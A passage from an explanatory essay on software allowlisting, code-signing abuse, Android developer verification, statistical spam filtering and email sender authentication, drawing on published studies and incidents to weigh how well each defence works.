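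An attack can also take place entirely in memory. Bontchev describes a Word document with a deliberately corrupted field. When Word reads the field, it writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, which causes the computer to execute code hidden elsewhere in the document. The only program running is Word, which is on the allowlist. The hidden code usually downloads an ordinary malicious program, which the allowlist can stop, but the code could instead do its damage directly, with all the permissions of the person who opened the document. CodeRed, which spread in 2001, arrived as a request to a web server and passed from one server's memory to another's without saving a file. Sedgewick and colleagues found that most allowlisting products still examined only files in storage.

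Attackers can also use programs that are already on the computer, a practice known as living off the land. PowerShell, for example, is a Windows tool that administrators use to automate their work, but it can also run an attacker's commands. MSBuild is a Microsoft tool that builds software from a project file, which can contain code for MSBuild to run. An attacker therefore needs to supply only a text file. MSBuild, like Hardy's compiler, is a legitimate program that will then follow the attacker's instructions. Its hash, publisher and folder all match the allowlist, so none of the three kinds of rule will stop it.

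Microsoft responded by publishing a blocklist for use with the allowlist. In *Microsoft recommended block rules* (May 2019), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security urged administrators to block any program on the list that they weren't using. Microsoft compiled the list with the help of outside security researchers and has continued to revise it. The May 2022 version, described in BornCity's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022), includes several little-known Windows components, such as addinprocess.exe. App Control applies blocking rules first, so these programs stay blocked even if a publisher rule allows everything from Microsoft.

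The blocklist is another case of enumerating badness, but on a smaller scale, because it needs to include only approved programs that attackers can misuse. Somebody still has to discover each one, and administrators have to keep their copies of the list up to date. Some organisations also can't block everything on it, since programmers may need MSBuild and administrators may need PowerShell. App Control can also apply its policy to scripts, including those that PowerShell runs, so PowerShell remains available for approved work.

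### The Australian evidence

A much-repeated figure in favour of allowlisting comes from the Australian Signals Directorate, then also known as the Defence Signals Directorate. Its *Top four mitigation strategies to protect your ICT system* (2012) recommends application allowlisting, prompt updates for applications, prompt updates for operating systems, and fewer users with administrative privileges. It reports that in at least 85% of the intrusions the agency handled in 2011, the attackers used simple techniques that all four measures together would have mitigated.

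The agency based the figure on its judgement about past incidents and did not compare organisations that had adopted the measures with others that hadn't. The figure leaves out intrusions that nobody detected or reported. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from allowlisting, since an attack that exploits an old flaw in Word might fail because Word is up to date.

Two later accounts, the Australian Signals Directorate's *‘Top 4’ strategies to mitigate targeted cyber intrusions* and iTnews' *Overhaul of ASD's Top 4 cyber threat strategies*, apply the percentage to "intrusion techniques" instead of intrusions. The two quantities differ because a single common technique can account for many intrusions, just as a single file can account for many infections in antivirus statistics.

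The Defence Signals Directorate's *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2012) ranks 35 measures by the agency's own judgement of their effectiveness. Allowlisting comes first, up from fourth the year before, and antivirus software comes 25th. Allowlisting can make it harder for an attacker to run the first malicious program, spread through the network or send data out, while antivirus helps only against the first of these. But the agency rated the initial cost of allowlisting as high and user resistance to it as medium, and rated both as low for antivirus.

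To reduce the disruption, a companion document from the Defence Signals Directorate suggests starting with senior executives and their assistants. They are likely targets and usually run only a few applications, such as Office, an email program and a browser. Executives who learn that the allowlist blocked a malicious attachment sent to them may also support extending it to other staff. The document describes allowlisting as a reasonable barrier to intrusions of low to moderate sophistication, if the organisation chooses and configures the product well.

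The agency later expanded the four measures into the Essential Eight and began grading organisations on each measure, from Maturity Level 0 to 3. Its term for allowlisting is application control. In the 2024–25 financial year, 48% of Australian government bodies reached at least Level 2 for application control, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025). The figure was 57% in 2022–23 and 36% in 2023–24. Only 22% reached Level 2 on all eight measures in 2024–25. The results come from a survey that 180 bodies answered about their own systems.

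In November 2023 the agency made Level 2 harder to reach, so the drop after 2022–23 doesn't mean that government bodies were abandoning their allowlists. The agency made the change partly because attackers were increasingly "living off the land", or using legitimate tools already on the system. Organisations now had to use Microsoft's recommended blocklist, previously required only for Level 3, and review their rules every year. Those that had an allowlist but hadn't taken these steps no longer qualified.

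Even so, 48% is low for a measure that the agency had ranked first in 2012. Since July 2022, government policy has required the 101 respondents classed as noncorporate bodies, but not the other 79, to reach Level 2 on all eight measures. Old technology partly explains the low figure, since 59% of respondents said it had affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight. Many more respondents, 81%, were at Level 2 or above for restrictions on Office macros, which the agency grades separately.

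### Phones, kiosks and general-purpose PCs

Allowlisting is easiest on a machine with a fixed job. Sedgewick and colleagues give the example of a public kiosk that runs only a web browser and its security software. Allowlists can also be easy to write for industrial control systems, because they run a small set of specialised programs. But many of these systems use unusual platforms that allowlisting products don't support, and blocking a legitimate program by mistake could interrupt equipment that has to keep working. The administrator therefore needs to test the list carefully before enforcing it.

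Phones run a much wider range of software, and most of their owners are not experts. In 2009 one of Schneier's readers pointed out that iPhone owners were in effect already relying on allowlisting alone, which Bontchev had predicted home users would never do. Unless its owner had unlocked it, an iPhone ran only apps from Apple's App Store, apps that registered developers were testing, and JavaScript in the browser.

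The app store avoids much of the work that overwhelmed Bit9, which had to find the world's legitimate programs itself. Developers who want to reach iPhone users submit their apps to Apple. Updates also come through the store, so Apple approves each new version before it reaches the phone. The owner never has to decide whether an unlisted program is safe, because there is no warning to dismiss. Companies can run their own app stores for employees' phones, and Sedgewick and colleagues note that a company then approves an app once instead of configuring thousands of devices to recognise it.

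They nevertheless thought allowlisting was often infeasible on phones, since people buy phones partly to get a wide variety of apps quickly and cheaply. They were considering lists that an employer draws up, which are necessarily narrower than a public app store's. Millions of people can accept a list if it already contains almost everything they want.

Such a list is harder to apply to a general-purpose PC. Its owner may depend on decades of software that no store has reviewed, and a programmer creates a new executable file with every build. Schneier's reader thought that making the iPhone safe had also made it "a very fancy appliance" instead of a general-purpose computer. The iPhone's list also gives Apple the power over developers that worried Bontchev. The store's reviewers still have to inspect programs from strangers to decide which to accept, and Cohen's proof applies to any automated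 tool they use for this.

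## Signed software and verified publishers

Code signing records who published a program, so a developer can distribute it through any website and the user's computer can still check its origin. Unlike app store review, code signing does not involve judging what the program does. Publisher rules in allowlists depend on code signing, and many antivirus products skip some signed files.

### From private key to trusted program

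Kim, Kwon and Dumitras describe in *Certified Malware* how code signing works on Windows. The publisher generates a pair of keys, then applies to a certification authority, usually a company, which checks the applicant's identity and issues a certificate. The certificate contains the publisher's name and public key, and the authority signs it with its own private key. A second authority may have certified the first in the same way. The chain of certificates has to end in a root certificate that the user's computer already trusts.

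To release a program, the publisher signs its hash. Certificates typically expire after one to three years, but people keep using programs for much longer. The publisher can therefore send the hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the result. The publisher distributes the signature, certificates and timestamp with the program.

The user's computer checks the digital signature and follows the chain of certificates to the root. It uses the timestamp to confirm that the publisher signed the program before the certificate expired. It can also look up whether the certification authority has revoked the certificate, for example because someone stole the key.

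Timestamps complicate revocation. Suppose a certificate is valid throughout 2025, a thief uses it to sign malware on 10 May, and the publisher notices in September. The certificate authority must choose a date from which to revoke it. If it chooses 1 September, the malware's signature remains valid because its timestamp is earlier. If it chooses the day the certificate was issued, the malware fails the check, but so does every legitimate program signed with the certificate. The best choice is 10 May, but the authority may not know when the theft happened.

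A valid digital signature proves that someone with access to a particular private key signed exactly this data. A timestamp shows that they signed it by a certain time, and in the certificate an authority vouches that the key belongs to the named publisher. None of this proves that the program is harmless, or that the publisher chose to sign it, knew what was in it, or is honest.

### Stuxnet, Bit9 and SolarWinds

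Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. It included device drivers, which have deep access to Windows, and its makers signed them with keys stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies. One was Realtek, whose certificate was genuine, so Windows accepted the drivers signed with its key. The certificate authority later revoked the certificate as of the day the attackers had signed the malware. Kim and colleagues found that this also invalidated the legitimate programs Realtek had signed after that day.

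Since 1 June 2023, the CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for certification authorities, has required publishers to keep their signing keys in hardware modules, which sign data without releasing the key. This makes keys harder to steal, but an attacker who takes over a computer connected to the module may still be able to get a file signed.

In February 2013, Bit9, an allowlisting company with billions of files in its catalogue, disclosed that attackers had gained access to one of its signing systems in 2012 and used a Bit9 certificate to sign malware. Bit9's product accepted anything with Bit9's digital signature, so the malware could run on computers that were supposed to block every unapproved program. The company said that three customers were affected, and that the intruders had got in because it had failed to install its own product on a handful of its computers.

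In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, the publisher itself signed the malicious code. Attackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the system that compiled Orion, SolarWinds' program for managing networks, and installed a program of their own. When Microsoft's MSBuild started compiling Orion, the attackers' program replaced one source file with an altered copy, then put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result and released it as a normal update, which as many as 18,000 customers installed.

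Every check on that update correctly showed that it came from SolarWinds and that nobody had changed it since SolarWinds signed it. The hidden code was also hard to find by inspection, because it stayed inactive for up to two weeks, far longer than any scanner would run a file in an emulator. Compiling the same source code on a separate, clean system and comparing the results could have exposed the hidden code. That check would verify how the publisher had built the program as well as who had released it.

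A cruder program, Induc, had exploited the same weakness in 2009. It infected the files used to compile software written in the Delphi programming language, so programmers unknowingly built it into their products and sometimes signed them. Kim and colleagues found infections on 93,016 computers, only 180 of which were used to compile Delphi programs.

### Counting signed malware

Kim and colleagues wanted to know how common such abuse was outside famous cases. They began with about 70 million files that Symantec's products had flagged on customers' computers, and found that roughly one in 67 carried a digital signature. They then removed adware and other merely unwanted programs, and kept only files that at least 20 antivirus products had flagged, to be sure that the rest were malicious. This left 325 files, of which 189 had a correct signature. The attackers had used 111 certificates to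 make those signatures.

The researchers then worked out how the attackers had obtained each certificate. If it was also used to sign harmless programs, they concluded that it belonged to a real software publisher. They attributed 72 certificates to stolen keys and three to programmers' infected machines. If they found only malware signed with a certificate, they suspected that the attacker had deceived the certificate authority. In 22 cases the attacker seemed to have impersonated a real company or person, such as a Korean delivery firm, and in five to have used a shell company. The method can fail if an attacker signs a few harmless programs as cover. But eight of the 23 publishers the researchers contacted replied, and all eight confirmed that the certificates were theirs. Five of the eight hadn't known about the abuse.

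Many attackers didn't need a certificate. In 101 of the 325 files, the digital signature didn't match the contents, probably because someone had copied it from another program. A copied signature should be useless, because it fails verification. To test this, Kim and colleagues made ten new samples by attaching copied signatures to five pieces of ransomware, which locks up a victim's files for money. Thirty-four antivirus products that had recognised the originals missed at least one of the new samples, and three products missed eight of the ten. The researchers believe that the products used signatures to decide which files to scan first or skip, without verifying them properly, so a shortcut based on origin weakened the inspection of content.

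*Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is larger than the 2017 study. It covers 1.33 million signed malware files, most of them signed after 2017. Most had invalid digital signatures, but 228,206 used certificates from publicly trusted authorities. Of those, 91,346 still passed Microsoft's official verification tool when the researchers checked.

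They passed partly because the authorities had revoked only 2,072 of the 11,797 certificates involved, or 17.6%. Kim and colleagues had found a rate of 24.3%. Zhao and colleagues counted a file as malicious if as few as three antivirus products flagged it, so their collection probably includes more doubtful cases, where an authority might reasonably decline to revoke. The lower rate therefore may not mean that authorities have become more careless. Authorities also set the revocation date too late for 322 of the 1,354 revoked certificates that the researchers could check against timestamps.

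Some certificates can no longer be revoked. A certificate authority has to sign its list of revoked certificates, and by default Windows accepts the list only if the authority signs it with the same intermediate certificate it used to issue the certificates. If the authority destroys the intermediate certificate's key after that certificate expires, as one set of industry standards requires, it can't publish a revocation that Windows will accept, but signatures on malware with old timestamps stay valid. Zhao and colleagues call certificates in this position "ghost certificates" and found that 3,789 of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates they examined met the conditions.

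Authorities also struggle to recognise a customer they have already caught. One attacker obtained 16 more certificates from the authority Sectigo after it had revoked the first two. Other applicants changed "LLC" to its Russian equivalent, or replaced a capital I in a company's name with a lowercase L. A human reviewer might easily miss such a change, and a computer treats the two names as different.

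### Signing malware for a fee

Identity checks became more important once hardware modules made signing keys harder to copy, and criminals began to sell ways around the checks. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that had been signing other criminals' malware since at least May 2025. The group used Microsoft's Artifact Signing service, which issues certificates to developers who pass an identity check. Microsoft thinks the group very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities. The group created more than a thousand certificates, and its customers paid thousands of dollars to have their files signed. One customer bought advertisements that led people looking for Microsoft Teams to a fake but signed installer, which gave the attackers remote access to the computer.

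Each certificate lasted only 72 hours. A short life limits how long an attacker can use a certificate and how many legitimate programs revoking it will break. But an attacker needs to sign a file only once, and a timestamp can keep the signature valid after the certificate expires. Zhao and colleagues, whose samples end in 2024, had found unusually little abuse of Microsoft's certificates and suggested that the company's safeguards might be highly effective, but Fox Tempest got past them within months.

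Microsoft seized the group's website in May 2026 and took hundreds of its virtual machines offline. The operators then tried to move their customers to a different signing service, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026). Abuse of Microsoft's own signing service continued after the takedown. In November, Rogue Authority's *A signed “photo” that installs Python* (2026), an analysis carried out by an AI agent, described a remote-control program disguised as a phone photo. The program had a Microsoft certificate, valid for three days, in the name of an audiovisual company. Microsoft has since revoked the certificate.

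Other attackers targeted the certificate authorities. In April 2026, someone used the customer chat at DigiCert, one of the largest, to send support staff a malicious file disguised as a screenshot. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* explains that the attacker then used a support tool to read the codes for Extended Validation certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. These certificates require stricter identity checks, but the checks didn't help because the attacker collected certificates approved for genuine customers. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, 27 of which it tied to the attacker. SANS reports that it dated the revocations back to the day of issue, so an early timestamp couldn't keep the malware's signature valid.

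Attackers can sometimes get a malicious file with a publisher's valid signature without breaking in or using a false identity. Unmitigated Risk's *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain* (2025), by a former Microsoft product manager responsible for Windows code signing, describes how two remote-support products made this possible. ConnectWise stored the address of the controlling server in a part of the installer that the digital signature doesn't cover, so an attacker could substitute their own address and the file would still verify. Atera let anyone with an email address start a free trial and download an installer tied to their account, which Atera then signed. Attackers passed off both products as an app from the company River Financial. Atera's signing system resembles Hardy's compiler because it used the company's authority to sign files for strangers.

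Valid digital signatures never proved what software would do, and the essay concludes that they no longer reveal anything meaningful about its behaviour. They still correctly identify Atera as the signer, so a company that doesn't use Atera can block everything it signs. For a company that does use Atera, blocking by hash fails because every customised installer has a different hash, and blocking the certificate would disable the company's own support software.

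Despite these failures, code signing makes attacks more expensive. Storm's operators could produce a new file every 15 minutes at almost no cost, while Fox Tempest's customers paid thousands of dollars and waited in a queue. Revoking one certificate can also invalidate every file signed with it, including files no scanner has seen.

### Android's identity check

Google is now applying a similar check to Android, which billions of people use. Android owners have always been able to sideload apps (install them from outside an app store). In August 2025, *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025) announced that developers would have to verify their identity and register their apps, even if they never used Google's store. Frey compares this to an ID check at an airport, which is separate from the screening of bags, because Google will confirm who the developer is without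 reviewing the app. The requirement is meant to prevent developers from quickly returning under another name after Google removes their harmful apps.

Android's new sideloading rules took effect on schedule on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, according to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026). Seven app stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, were due to begin checking registrations in those countries. By 19 November, Google had scheduled the worldwide expansion for January 2027, according to *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026).

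Google justified the policy by comparing sideloaded apps with those in its own store. In the announcement, Frey reported over 50 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. By March 2026 the figure was over 90 times, according to *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026). Neither post specifies whether the figures refer to apps, installations or something else.

Both figures also predate enforcement, and they compare two sources of apps that differ in much more than identity checks. Google screens the apps in its store and removes harmful ones. Suppose attackers submitted equal numbers of malicious apps to Google Play and to websites that accept everything, and Google's screening rejected 98% of them. The websites would have 50 times as much malware, even if nobody checked developers' identities. If screening rejected 98.9%, the ratio would be about 90. Attackers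 who expect rejection may also avoid the store, which would raise the ratio further.

A better test would compare the change in malware infections after September in the first four countries with the change in similar countries where the rules didn't yet apply. The worldwide rollout leaves only about three months for that comparison. Google could also measure how long banned developers take to return. Frey writes that Google has seen how helpful verification is since introducing it on Google Play in 2023, but gives no figures.

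The Windows experience suggests that criminals will respond with stolen identities and paid intermediaries. Google has one advantage over the Windows system because it keeps a single register, so a developer it has banned can't apply to a competitor. On Windows, Zhao and colleagues found abused certificates from 46 different authorities.

Many developers object to that single register. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the policy, points out that developers must pay Google a fee, accept its terms, and provide government identification, evidence of their signing key, and a list of their apps' identifiers. The campaign argues that people will no longer be able to write an app and share it with friends without Google's approval. It also quotes F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, which calls the policy an "existential threat".

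Google has responded with several exceptions. Students and hobbyists can open a free account with only an email address and share apps with up to 20 devices. Users can still install unregistered apps from a connected computer with a developer tool called ADB, or on the phone itself through what Google calls the advanced flow, which requires several steps and a 24-hour wait. Help Net Security's *Google sets timeline for Android developer verification enforcement* explains that Google designed its checkpoints to resist coercion scams, in which a criminal pressures someone into installing an app. The wait gives the victim time to hang up and ask somebody for advice.

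The campaign's claim of "no opt-out" is therefore wrong, at least for users willing to wait. But the exceptions don't fully answer the objection, because twenty devices may be enough for a family or a class but not for a volunteer whose app has a thousand users. That volunteer must either register or ask each new user to go through the advanced flow. Google reports that more than 99% of apps on Google Play are already registered, but the developers most affected are those who distribute elsewhere.

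Collecting identity documents creates a risk that they will be stolen. In November 2026, DigiCert reported a separate breach in which an outsider had accessed customers' passports and driver's licences (Greig, 2026, *Certificate authority DigiCert reports data breach involving business customer info*). DigiCert had no evidence that anyone had misused the documents, but Fox Tempest is thought to have used stolen identities to pass Microsoft's checks.

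## Spam filtering by content

Email had no widely used equivalent of code signing in the early 2000s, so filters had to judge most messages from strangers by their content.

### From rules to word counts

Programmers usually started by writing rules to recognise spam. In *A Plan for Spam*, Paul Graham (2002) reports that one rule, looking for the word "click", caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his other mail. He spent about six months writing such rules, but the last few percent of spam proved very hard to recognise, and stricter rules gave him more false positives.

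Other filters kept a checksum of each known spam message and blocked any message that matched. These had the same weakness as scan signatures. Graham expected spammers to fill in templates with varying words if checksums ever became a serious obstacle.

He had more success with statistics. He took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones from his own mail, and his program counted how often each word occurred in each collection. If a word occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* legitimate ones, the probability that a message containing it is spam is:

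p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

Suppose a word occurs 100 times in 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in 4,000 legitimate ones. Graham's formula doubles the legitimate count, so the word's spam probability is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.005), or 0.83. Without the doubling it would be 0.91. Graham doubled the count to reduce false positives, and found by trial and error that this worked well. He also kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and gave words the filter had never seen a probability of 0.4.

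When a message arrives, the filter picks the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them. Three words from a spam message that Graham received are enough to show how: "guarantee" (0.976), "prices" (0.936) and "python" (0.01). The filter multiplies the three probabilities, then multiplies their complements (the probabilities that the message is not spam), and compares the two products:

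0.976 × 0.936 × 0.01 = 0.00914

0.024 × 0.064 × 0.99 = 0.00152

0.00914 / (0.00914 + 0.00152) ≈ 0.86

Graham treated a message as spam if its score was above 0.9, so a message scored on these three words would get through. "Guarantee" and "prices" alone would give 0.998. "Python" lowers the score because it was common in Graham's legitimate mail, as he wrote about programming languages. For somebody whose mail had never contained the word, "python" would count as 0.4 and the score would be 0.997. The real message also contained "perl", "tcl" and the name of one of Graham's friends, and it reached his inbox.

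This method is called naive Bayes. Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability with new evidence. The method is naive because it treats words as independent, although "money" and "back" tend to occur together. Graham's version also assumes that a message is as likely to be spam as not before the filter looks at any words.

Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages, with no false positives. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) describes an improved version that missed 4 of about 1,750 spam messages in a month. By then he had counted five false positives among about 7,740 legitimate emails, or 0.06%, but he didn't trust this figure because the sample was small. He trained and tested both versions only on his own mail. Pantel and Lin's 1998 Bayesian filter caught only 92% of spam, with 1.16% false positives. Graham thought this was mainly because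 it ignored message headers, and it had also learned from only 160 spam messages.

Graham weighted false positives more heavily because, for most people, losing a legitimate email is about ten times as bad as receiving spam. He also noticed that better filters make each false positive more dangerous, because people stop checking the spam folder when nearly everything in it is spam, and miss any legitimate email that lands there.

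### Misspellings, pictures and innocent words

Spammers first tried to disguise the words that identified their mail as spam. Writing "vi@gra" evades a rule that looks for the correct spelling, but it can make the message easier for a statistical filter to catch. Legitimate mail almost never contains "vi@gra", so once the filter has learned it, the misspelling is stronger evidence of spam than the original word.

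Spammers can hide text from a word-based filter by putting it in a picture, unless the filter can read images. The headers and any links still provide evidence. Attackers now use QR codes in a similar way, to hide a web address from software that reads only text. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) counted 8.3 million QR code attacks in June 2026, down from 18.7 million in March. In almost all of them, the code was in an attached PDF or Word file.

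Spammers can also leave the suspicious words in and add innocent ones to outweigh them, as "python" did by accident. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each of two filters. They trained both filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label as spam or legitimate. One filter used naive Bayes. The other used maximum entropy, which also adds up a weight for each word, but chooses the weights together to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible.

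Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam to the filter, because many spammers were already adding them. Common English words worked poorly, and an attacker would typically need about a thousand or more of them. Words that were frequent in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better, and an attacker could pick them without access to the filter.

An attacker who can send test messages through the filter does better still. The attacker starts with a legitimate message and changes it into a spam message one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The attacker then adds one dictionary word at a time to this message, which is only just spam, and any word that gets it through is a good word. Further tests can find the strongest good words.

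| How the attacker chose the words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| From public texts, without testing | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083 test messages) | 20 (4,262 test messages) |
| Strongest words found by testing | 29 (61,982 test messages) | 9 (68,987 test messages) |

Before the attacks, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but attackers who could test messages against it could defeat it much more easily because it gave some words very large weights. Accuracy on ordinary spam was therefore a poor guide to how well a filter would do against an adaptive attacker.

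Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. In a second experiment, the attacks reduced the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and almost 100%, depending on the filter and the attack. After they retrained the filters with examples of the attacks, the amount blocked returned to within 1.5% of its original level. They didn't test what happens when the attacker then searches for new words, and wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" retraining is faster.

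Retraining can also make a filter less accurate, because if spammers keep adding ordinary words to their messages, the filter may learn to associate those words with spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) discusses an experiment in which a filter poisoned this way produced more false positives.

### What large providers gained

Graham wanted everyone to have a personal filter. Spammers would then have to send a test mailing for every change to a message, instead of testing each change on a copy of the filter on their own computer. A filter shared by all of a provider's users offers less of this protection, because a spammer can open an account and test messages on it. But most people label too few messages to train a good filter, which is why Lowd and Meek pooled the labels from Hotmail's users.

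Pooling reports lets one person's report protect everybody else, but there are more reports than human staff could read. According to 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024), Google trained a language model on spam, phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or other information) and malware. The model helped Gmail block 20% more spam and review 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. Providers also use reports to judge a sender's reputation.

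A large provider also sees many copies of the same campaign. On 1 June 2026, Microsoft observed a fraudster send emails to more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in less than three hours. The average organisation received fewer than two emails, too few to reveal a pattern. Microsoft could compare messages across thousands of organisations and see that a script had produced them.

Filters need to adapt quickly because attacks change often. Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. A provider can retrain its filter centrally, without waiting for users to install an update. It can also remove a message from inboxes after delivery if it later recognises the campaign, though this is too late for anyone who has already acted on the email.

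### Blocking rates in 2026

According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. Google made these measurements itself and doesn't explain how. It gave the same 99.9% figure in 2017, according to ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*. In October 2026, Google said it was blocking 100 million phishing attempts a day (Ramírez, 2026, *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios*).

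Ten million blocked messages a minute is about 14 billion a day. If that were exactly 99.9% of the total, another 14 million would get through every day. Nobody can tell from the rate which messages those are. A provider also can't count harmful messages that neither it nor its users recognised.

Google doesn't give a false-positive rate either. Validity, a company that sells tools to email marketers, provides some indirect evidence. It found that the share of senders' mail reaching the Gmail inbox fell from 90.97% to 81.57% between the first and third quarters of 2026 (Alaa, *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says*). Many recipients may not have wanted that mail, so the drop doesn't measure false positives. But a filter could send much more legitimate mail to spam folders without any change in its blocking rate.

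Microsoft publishes a comparison with its competitors instead of a blocking rate. Microsoft reports that from February to April 2026, its Defender product missed 59% fewer serious threats than the next best email gateway it evaluated (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft chose the method and supplied the data.

*VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports an independent test of 11 filters on 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate emails over 16 days in May. Nine filters caught between 99.385% and 99.988% of the spam and flagged none of the legitimate emails, although one of them blocked two of 53 newsletters. Rspamd, a free, open-source filter, caught 68% of the spam and flagged 3.31% of the legitimate emails. Like Graham, the testers count false positives more heavily than missed spam. Their final score is the catch rate minus five times the false-positive rate.

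The published results don't include Gmail or Microsoft, and half of the companies that took part kept their results private. A filter that wrongly blocks one in 500 legitimate emails would still have about a 9% chance of blocking none of the 1,177 in the test. Most of the spam came from Project Honey Pot, which collects mail sent to decoy addresses. Spammers who send to every address they can find will reach those decoys, but a thief who writes to one company's accountant won't. The test therefore measures protection against bulk mail much better than protection against targeted fraud.

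### Why targeted fraud is harder to filter

Bulk spam is profitable only if the sender can reach huge numbers of people cheaply. Graham put the best response rate at 15 per million messages and the lowest price of sending a million at about $200, so each response cost the spammer about $13. A filter that blocks 95% of the messages raises that cost to about $267. Weakening the sales pitch may get more messages through, but fewer readers will respond. The spammer also has to send similar messages to many people, which gives the filter more examples to learn from.

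Someone trying to redirect a $12,000 payment can justify spending hours on one email. The first message needn't contain a request. In the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft found that 87–92% of opening emails in business email compromise were generic ones such as "Are you at your desk?" Only 3–8% asked for a particular transaction or document. Graham had predicted that filters would force spammers to send a line of neutral text with a link, which he expected to be unprofitable because so few people would respond. Fraudsters' opening messages often don't need a link, and one reply can be worth thousands of dollars.

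Some of this fraud is still sent in bulk. The 67,000 messages in the scripted campaign of 1 June contained no malicious links or attachments, but they shared technical features that a provider could look for. Content filtering is weakest when an attacker writes a message for one victim and never reuses it.

Filtering mistakes also do more harm when the email is a fraud than when it is an advertisement. A person can delete an unwanted advertisement in a second, and can retrieve a real email from the spam folder if they think to look, so a provider can reasonably filter aggressively and accept some errors. But if a fraudulent email persuades a company to pay a thief, filtering the email afterwards won't recover the money. The victim may also take weeks to recognise the fraud, so nobody reports the message in time to help train the filter.

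The supplier's invoice described earlier may contain little that a filter can detect. If a thief sends it from the supplier's own mailbox, a filter trained on the company's past mail will treat the supplier's name and the usual product descriptions as evidence that the message is legitimate. Only the bank account number is wrong, and Graham's original filter ignored any word made entirely of digits.

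## SPF, DKIM and DMARC: how sender authentication works

Mail servers exchange messages using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which lets a sender write any address in the From line. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, explains that any computer that sends mail can use any domain name. This is sometimes useful but is also a major obstacle to reducing spam.

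SPF, DKIM and DMARC are standards that let the owner of a domain publish information to help receiving servers detect forgeries. The owner puts it in the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory that computers use to look up domain names. A forger can type bank.example into an email, but can't normally change the DNS records for bank.example.

Suppose a bank emails the treasurer of a sports club to say that a statement is ready. The email has two sender addresses. The bank's server gives the first, bounces@bank.example, in the SMTP command MAIL FROM before it sends the message. Delivery failure notices go to this address, which the treasurer doesn't normally see. The second, alerts@bank.example, is in the From line, which the treasurer does see. The two are like the return address on an envelope and the letterhead on the letter inside, and SMTP doesn't require them to match.

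### SPF checks the sending server

With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the bank publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. A simple DNS record for this looks like:

`bank.example  TXT  "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all"`

The record is an allowlist that authorises one server, at the internet address 192.0.2.10, and "-all" refuses every other server. When a server connects to the club's mail provider and gives bounces@bank.example in the MAIL FROM command, the provider looks up the record and checks the server's address against it. The bank's own server passes, but a forger who connects from 203.0.113.5 and gives the same MAIL FROM address fails.

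The bank can end the record with "~all" if it isn't sure the list is complete. An unlisted server then gets a "softfail", which means it is probably not authorised. For a domain that never sends email, the bank can publish "v=spf1 -all", so every server fails.

An SPF check is less reliable when the domain owner's list of permitted servers is too broad. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) reports that receivers enforced SPF so laxly in the past that many domain owners published extremely broad lists. If a list covers a hosting company's whole network, the company's other customers may be able to send mail that passes.

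SPF also doesn't check the visible From line. A forger can register crook.example, publish an SPF record for it, and give an address at crook.example in the MAIL FROM command. The message correctly passes SPF because the server is authorized to send mail for crook.example. But the forger can still write alerts@bank.example in the From line, which is the address the treasurer will see.

Kitterman's document, RFC 7208, replaced an earlier version, RFC 4408, in April 2014. RFCs (Requests for Comments) are the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes internet standards.

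### DKIM checks the message

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a digital signature to each message. The bank's server computes a hash of the body, then uses its private key to sign that hash together with a selection of header fields, such as the From line, subject and date. It puts the result in a new header field, here in simplified form:

`DKIM-Signature: d=bank.example; s=nov2026; h=from:to:subject:date; bh=(hash of the body); b=(digital signature)`

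The d= value is the domain that signed the message, and h= lists the header fields covered. The s= value, named the selector, tells the receiving server which of the domain's keys to use. The server combines the selector and the domain to find the public key in the DNS:

`nov2026._domainkey.bank.example  TXT  "v=DKIM1; p=(public key)"`

It then uses this key to check the digital signature. The check will fail if anyone has changed the subject or added a sentence to the body.

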